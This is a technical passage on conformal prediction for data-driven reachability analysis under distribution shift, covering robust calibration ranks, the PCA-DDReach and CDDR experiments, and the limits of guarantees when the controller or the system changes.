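D_f(Q ‖ P) = ∫ f(dQ/dP) dP,

where P is the simulator's distribution, Q is the deployed system's, and dQ/dP is the ratio of their probability densities. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the distributions are equal. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation, and f(z) = z log z gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. All distributions Q whose divergence from P is at most τ form a ball of radius τ around the simulator's distribution.

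Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed a form of conformal prediction that holds for every distribution in such a ball. The method needs the function g(β), the smallest probability that any distribution in the ball can give to an event with probability β in the simulator. For coverage of 1−ε after the shift, the engineer finds the β for which g(β) = 1−ε and calibrates at that higher level. Under total variation, g(β) = β − τ, so the level is

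β = 1 − ε + τ.

By the usual argument, the ℓ-th smallest of L calibration scores bounds a new simulated score with probability at least ℓ/(L+1), so it bounds a real score with probability at least ℓ/(L+1) − τ. This is at least 1−ε if the rank ℓ is ⌈(L+1)(1−ε+τ)⌉.

Hashemi and colleagues give a slightly higher rank in *PCA-DDReach*:

ℓ = ⌈(L+1)(1+1/L)(1−ε+τ)⌉.

The general procedure for f-divergences multiplies the level by 1+1/L to account for the finite calibration set, which gives (1+1/L)(1−ε+τ). It then takes the quantile at this level from a list of the L scores and one infinite score, which brings the factor L+1 into the rank. Adding the infinite score repeats the finite-sample correction. Lindemann and colleagues leave out the infinite score and so get the lower rank.

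The two ranks differ by only about one. With L = 10,000 and 1−ε+τ = 0.99, they are 9,902 and 9,901. The difference matters for very small calibration sets, because the minimum calibration size at this level rises from 99 to 199.

Neither formula has a solution when τ is at least ε, because the required rank is then larger than L. No other formula can avoid this limit, because at a total variation distance of τ, a fraction τ of the real system's trajectories can go where the simulator's never do, and no bounded margin based on simulations is sure to contain them. A 95% guarantee therefore requires a shift below 0.05, and a 99.99% guarantee requires one below 0.0001.

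The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't have this cut-off, because it is infinite if the real system can reach states the simulator never does. A Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.04 also raises a 95% target to roughly 99%. A solution still exists at a radius of 0.5, but calibration would need about 1.2 million trajectories.

### The cost in width

In the *PCA-DDReach* powertrain study, the deployed system's noise has a covariance 20% larger than the simulator's. Hashemi and colleagues use τ = 0.04 as an upper bound on the resulting shift. To aim for 95% coverage despite this shift, they calibrate at about the 99% level, so 98 of the 10,000 calibration scores exceed the margin, compared with 499 for an ordinary 95% margin. They plot the resulting flowpipe for eight of the 27 state variables but do not report its coverage.

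How much wider the margin becomes depends on the tail of the scores.

| Score | Increase in width from the 95% to the 99% quantile |
|---|---|
| Largest of 100 independent Gaussian errors | 12% |
| One Gaussian error | 31% |
| One Laplace error | 54% |
| Tail of 1/r² | 124% |

Most of this increase covers shifts that may never occur. If one Gaussian noise error determined the score, a 20% larger covariance would shift the score distribution by about 0.04 in total variation. The error's standard deviation would rise by only 9.5%, so widening the margin by the same percentage would restore 95% coverage. The robust rule widens the margin by 31% because it covers every shift of that size, including one that moves 4% of trajectories from just inside the margin to just outside it.

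### The shift experiments of 2024

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues tested the robust margin on three deployed systems that differed from their simulators only in having more noise. For the quadcopter, they multiplied the noise covariance by 1.8 and then by 2.2. For the unstable Van der Pol oscillator, they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to about 0.138. Each calibration set had 10,000 trajectories.

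They compared the robust margin with an unadjusted one, which is set at the target coverage level with no correction for the shift. The table gives the share of scores within each margin and the share of trajectories within each region, both measured on the deployed system.

| | Quadcopter, smaller shift | Quadcopter, larger shift | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed limit τ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
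| Estimated shift | 0.1445 | 0.2395 | 0.2085 |
| Target coverage | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Scores, unadjusted margin | 70.86% | 49.64% | 55.73% |
| Scores, robust margin | 88.58% | 80.50% | 95.87% |
| Trajectories, unadjusted region | 100% | 100% | 56.52% |
| Trajectories, robust region | 100% | 100% | 95.91% |

In all three tests, the share of scores within the unadjusted margin was too low, while the share within the robust margin exceeded its target. For the quadcopter, however, the unadjusted region contained all 10,000 test trajectories even when more than half of the scores were outside the margin.

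The probable reason is that the quadcopter's region has more surplus than the oscillator's. The quadcopter has a wide initial set and a flowpipe from the approximate star-set method, so a trajectory whose error exceeds the margin usually stays inside the region. The oscillator has a tiny initial set and an exact flowpipe, so its region is little more than one predicted trajectory plus the margin, and almost every such trajectory leaves it.

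The full trajectory coverage on the quadcopter therefore doesn't show that the robust adjustment works, since the region would have contained these trajectories without it. The surplus is also not a dependable safeguard, because the engineer doesn't know its size in advance and it shrinks whenever a better surrogate or a more exact set computation tightens the region.

The robust margins also gave coverage well above their targets. For the oscillator, Hashemi and colleagues calibrated at 99.5% to allow for a loss of 22.5 percentage points, but score coverage fell by only 3.6 points. The unadjusted margin, calibrated at 77%, lost 21.3 points. Extra noise spreads out the scores and moves a large share of them past a threshold in the middle of the distribution, but only a small share past one far in the tail. The robust rule has to allow for the full shift at any threshold.

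The targets of 70% to 80% are well below what most safety claims require. At an estimated shift of 0.24, no total variation margin can give a 95% guarantee.

### When nobody knows the size of the shift

The guarantee is only as reliable as the value used for τ, and Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually don't know τ in advance. In their experiments, they estimated it by comparing 300,000 simulator trajectories with 300,000 from the deployed system. An engineer with that many real trajectories wouldn't need a robust margin, because calibrating on them directly gives the ordinary guarantee for the real system, even if the surrogate was trained on simulated data.

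Smaller samples give poor estimates of τ. With 1,000 trajectories from each system, the estimated difference in the probability of a single event has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, which is almost half the shift allowed at a 95% target. Total variation is the largest difference over all events, so its estimate is usually even less certain.

To measure the shift, the engineer needs to compare only the scores. Two sets of trajectories may differ in 1,200 dimensions, but the total variation distance between their score distributions is never larger than the distance between their trajectory distributions. This follows from the data processing inequality, because every event defined by the score is also an event defined by the trajectory. Estimating the shift from one number per trajectory is much easier than estimating it from full trajectories, but the estimate is valid only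 for that surrogate and that score.

Without real trajectories, the engineer can assume a range for the physical parameters, for instance that the noise is at most 20% stronger, and simulate systems across that range to find the largest shift in the scores. The guarantee then depends on the assumed range. Cauchois and colleagues instead develop estimators of how much shift to expect. These cannot use data from the future system, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) describes as a limitation of their setting, so they have to assume that future shifts resemble variation already in the data.

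More specific knowledge of the shift can reduce the correction needed. If only the distribution of initial states changes, weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration score in proportion to the ratio of the new density to the old density at its initial state. The engineer often knows both densities. If all flights now start in a part of the initial set that had a probability of 1/64, the calibration trajectories from that part get equal weight and all others get zero, so only about one in 64 is used.

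A total variation bound would be useless here because the distance between the old and new initial distributions is 63/64, far beyond any usable τ. The ratio of the densities gives a much better bound without recalibration. If the new density is nowhere more than c times the old one, the failure rate is at most cε. In this example c = 64, so the bound is 64ε, the same as the ε/p bound.

If both the initial distribution and the system's behaviour change, an engineer can treat the two changes separately. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) distinguishes a shift in the inputs from a shift in the outcomes for a given input. It criticises the method of Cauchois and colleagues for guarding against the worst joint shift, and reports tighter predictions when the two shifts are treated separately.

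Other measures of distance suit other kinds of shift. Lindemann and colleagues mention extensions that use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move. If a badly mounted sensor adds up to 2 millimetres to every score, the total variation distance can be large, especially when the scores had little spread, but widening the margin by 2 millimetres restores the guarantee.

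An engineer who can observe the system in use can also adjust the coverage level after every flight. Adaptive conformal prediction uses the rule

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if flight t exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers εₜ by 0.0095 and so widens the next margin, while a flight within the margin raises εₜ by 0.0005. The rule needs no limit on the shift, and each update is cheap because the surrogate flowpipe stays the same. However, it guarantees only that the average coverage approaches 1−ε over many flights. It cannot certify a system before its first flight.

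### A new controller

A new controller sends different commands and so takes the system to different states, while the surrogate still predicts what would have happened under the old controller. The old calibration scores are therefore a poor guide to the new loop's errors. Weighting doesn't solve this, because it requires trajectories from a given initial state to keep the same distribution.

With a fast simulator, an engineer can recalibrate. Recalibrating is harder if the trajectories come from hardware, perhaps recorded with exploratory commands before the controller existed. ScaRe-Kro can use one calibration across reference trajectories, but only if new references come from the same planner.

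*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* presents a method, CDDR, whose scores hardly depend on the controller. It assumes that the physical system is linear with unknown matrices A and B:

sₖ₊₁ = Asₖ + Buₖ + wₖ,

where uₖ is the command and wₖ is noise. A least-squares fit gives estimates Â and B̂. To predict a recorded trajectory, CDDR starts from its initial state and applies its recorded commands to the estimated model, so ŝₖ₊₁ = Âŝₖ + B̂uₖ. Subtracting this from the real dynamics gives the prediction error

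eₖ₊₁ = Aeₖ + (A − Â)ŝₖ + (B − B̂)uₖ + wₖ.

If the estimates are exact, the two middle terms vanish and only the accumulated noise remains. The controller then has no effect on the error, even if its commands react to the noise, because the same commands enter the real and predicted trajectories. If the estimates are imperfect, the controller and the initial state affect the error only through those two terms, which are proportional to the model error.

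The surrogate flowpipe must not depend on the controller either. CDDR therefore computes the states that the estimated model can reach from the initial set under any sequence of allowed commands. This makes the flowpipe larger than a single controller requires. Suppose each command is added to the state. If the state starts between −1 and 1 and the controller always moves it halfway to zero, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Allowing every command from −0.5 to 0.5 in every state gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5, which is three times as wide.

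### What CDDR guarantees

For trajectories like those used in calibration, CDDR guarantees coverage of at least 1−ε with confidence 1−β over the draw of the calibration set. The guarantee requires independent trajectories with initial states and commands inside the given sets. The noise at each step must be independent of the initial state and earlier noise, but it can be unbounded.

For the guarantee to cover a new controller, the noise must keep the same distribution, the commands must stay within the allowed set, and the margin must be larger. Let ρ be a bound on the model error's contribution to the score for all allowed initial states and commands, and let q be the threshold from calibration. Removing the model error would change each calibration score by at most ρ, so the threshold for the noise alone is at most q + ρ. Model error can add up to another ρ to the score of a new trajectory,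 so a threshold of q + 2ρ is valid for every allowed controller and initial distribution.

ρ is hard to find because it depends on the true matrices. The CDDR paper leaves it to future work to find a bound that can be computed from data. Its experiments use q without the extra 2ρ, so their results for new controllers have no formal guarantee.

### The CDDR experiments

The main experiment used a five-dimensional linear system with Gaussian noise over five steps of 0.05 seconds. CDDR used 100 trajectories for training and 100 for calibration, all with random initial states and commands. For a target of 95% coverage at 95% confidence, the threshold was the second-largest calibration score.

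The experiment compares CDDR with two methods that calibrate the states directly. One scores a trajectory by its distance from the whole surrogate flowpipe, and the other fits a box to the states at each step without using a model. The table gives average coverage over 20 calibration sets.

| Test trajectories | CDDR, scores | CDDR, trajectories | Distance from flowpipe | Box without model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
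| Same as in calibration | 98.0% | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Start at corners of the initial set | 97.7% | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 98.1% | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start, constant extreme command | 97.9% | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

CDDR's score coverage hardly changes between the rows, which is good evidence that the model error was small in this test. Its trajectory coverage is weaker evidence because of the region's surplus.

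The score based on distance from the flowpipe fails when trajectories start at the corners. In calibration, most trajectories stay well inside the flowpipe, so noise rarely pushes them far out of it and the threshold is small. Trajectories that run along the flowpipe's boundary need much less noise to leave the region. This score therefore gives a smaller region but loses protection against changes in the initial distribution and the controller. CDDR's set at the last step has about six times the volume of the other two and is about 1.4 times as wide in a typical dimension.

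A score based on one-step errors would also depend on the controller only through the model error, but the region would then need a separate margin for each step's noise. Its median volume at the last step was 11 times as large.

In a separate test with 1,000 calibration sets, CDDR's score coverage fell below 95% for 3.7% of the sets, within the 5% that the confidence level allows. With the ordinary conformal rank, coverage fell below 95% for 44.2% of them. The higher confidence made the last reachable set's volume 27% larger with 100 calibration trajectories and 3% larger with 5,000.

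The CDDR paper also compares CDDR with a guaranteed method that computes the states reachable under every linear model consistent with the data and a known noise bound. On average, the guaranteed sets had 2.6 times the volume of CDDR's for one kind of noise and 47 million times the volume for another (about 34 times the width in a typical dimension). However, the guaranteed sets must contain every possible trajectory, while CDDR's must contain only 95%.

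If the state measurements are noisy, CDDR also needs a bound that the noise rarely exceeds. It enlarges the initial set and the final region by this bound, and the guaranteed coverage falls by the probability that the noise exceeds the bound at some step. In tests with three kinds of measurement noise and a guaranteed coverage of 95%, the sets contained all test states.

### Nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems, CDDR fits a separate linear model with a constant offset at each time step. The guarantee still holds for trajectories like those used in calibration, as it does for any surrogate. On a two-dimensional nonlinear system, the sets contained 99.96% of test trajectories. When a single linear model was used for all steps, the final set had 2.8 times the volume, and up to 67 times when the nonlinearity was stronger.

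The argument for new controllers relies on linearity, so it doesn't extend to nonlinear systems. In a nonlinear system, the effect of noise depends on the state, so a new controller can change the errors even if the model is perfect. The local models also describe only the states that the training trajectories reached at each step, and a new controller may take the system to other states. The nonlinear test system has no control input, so the experiment doesn't measure how much coverage would fall under a new controller. An engineer who changes the controller in a nonlinear neural control loop, such as the quadcopter's, therefore still needs new calibration trajectories.
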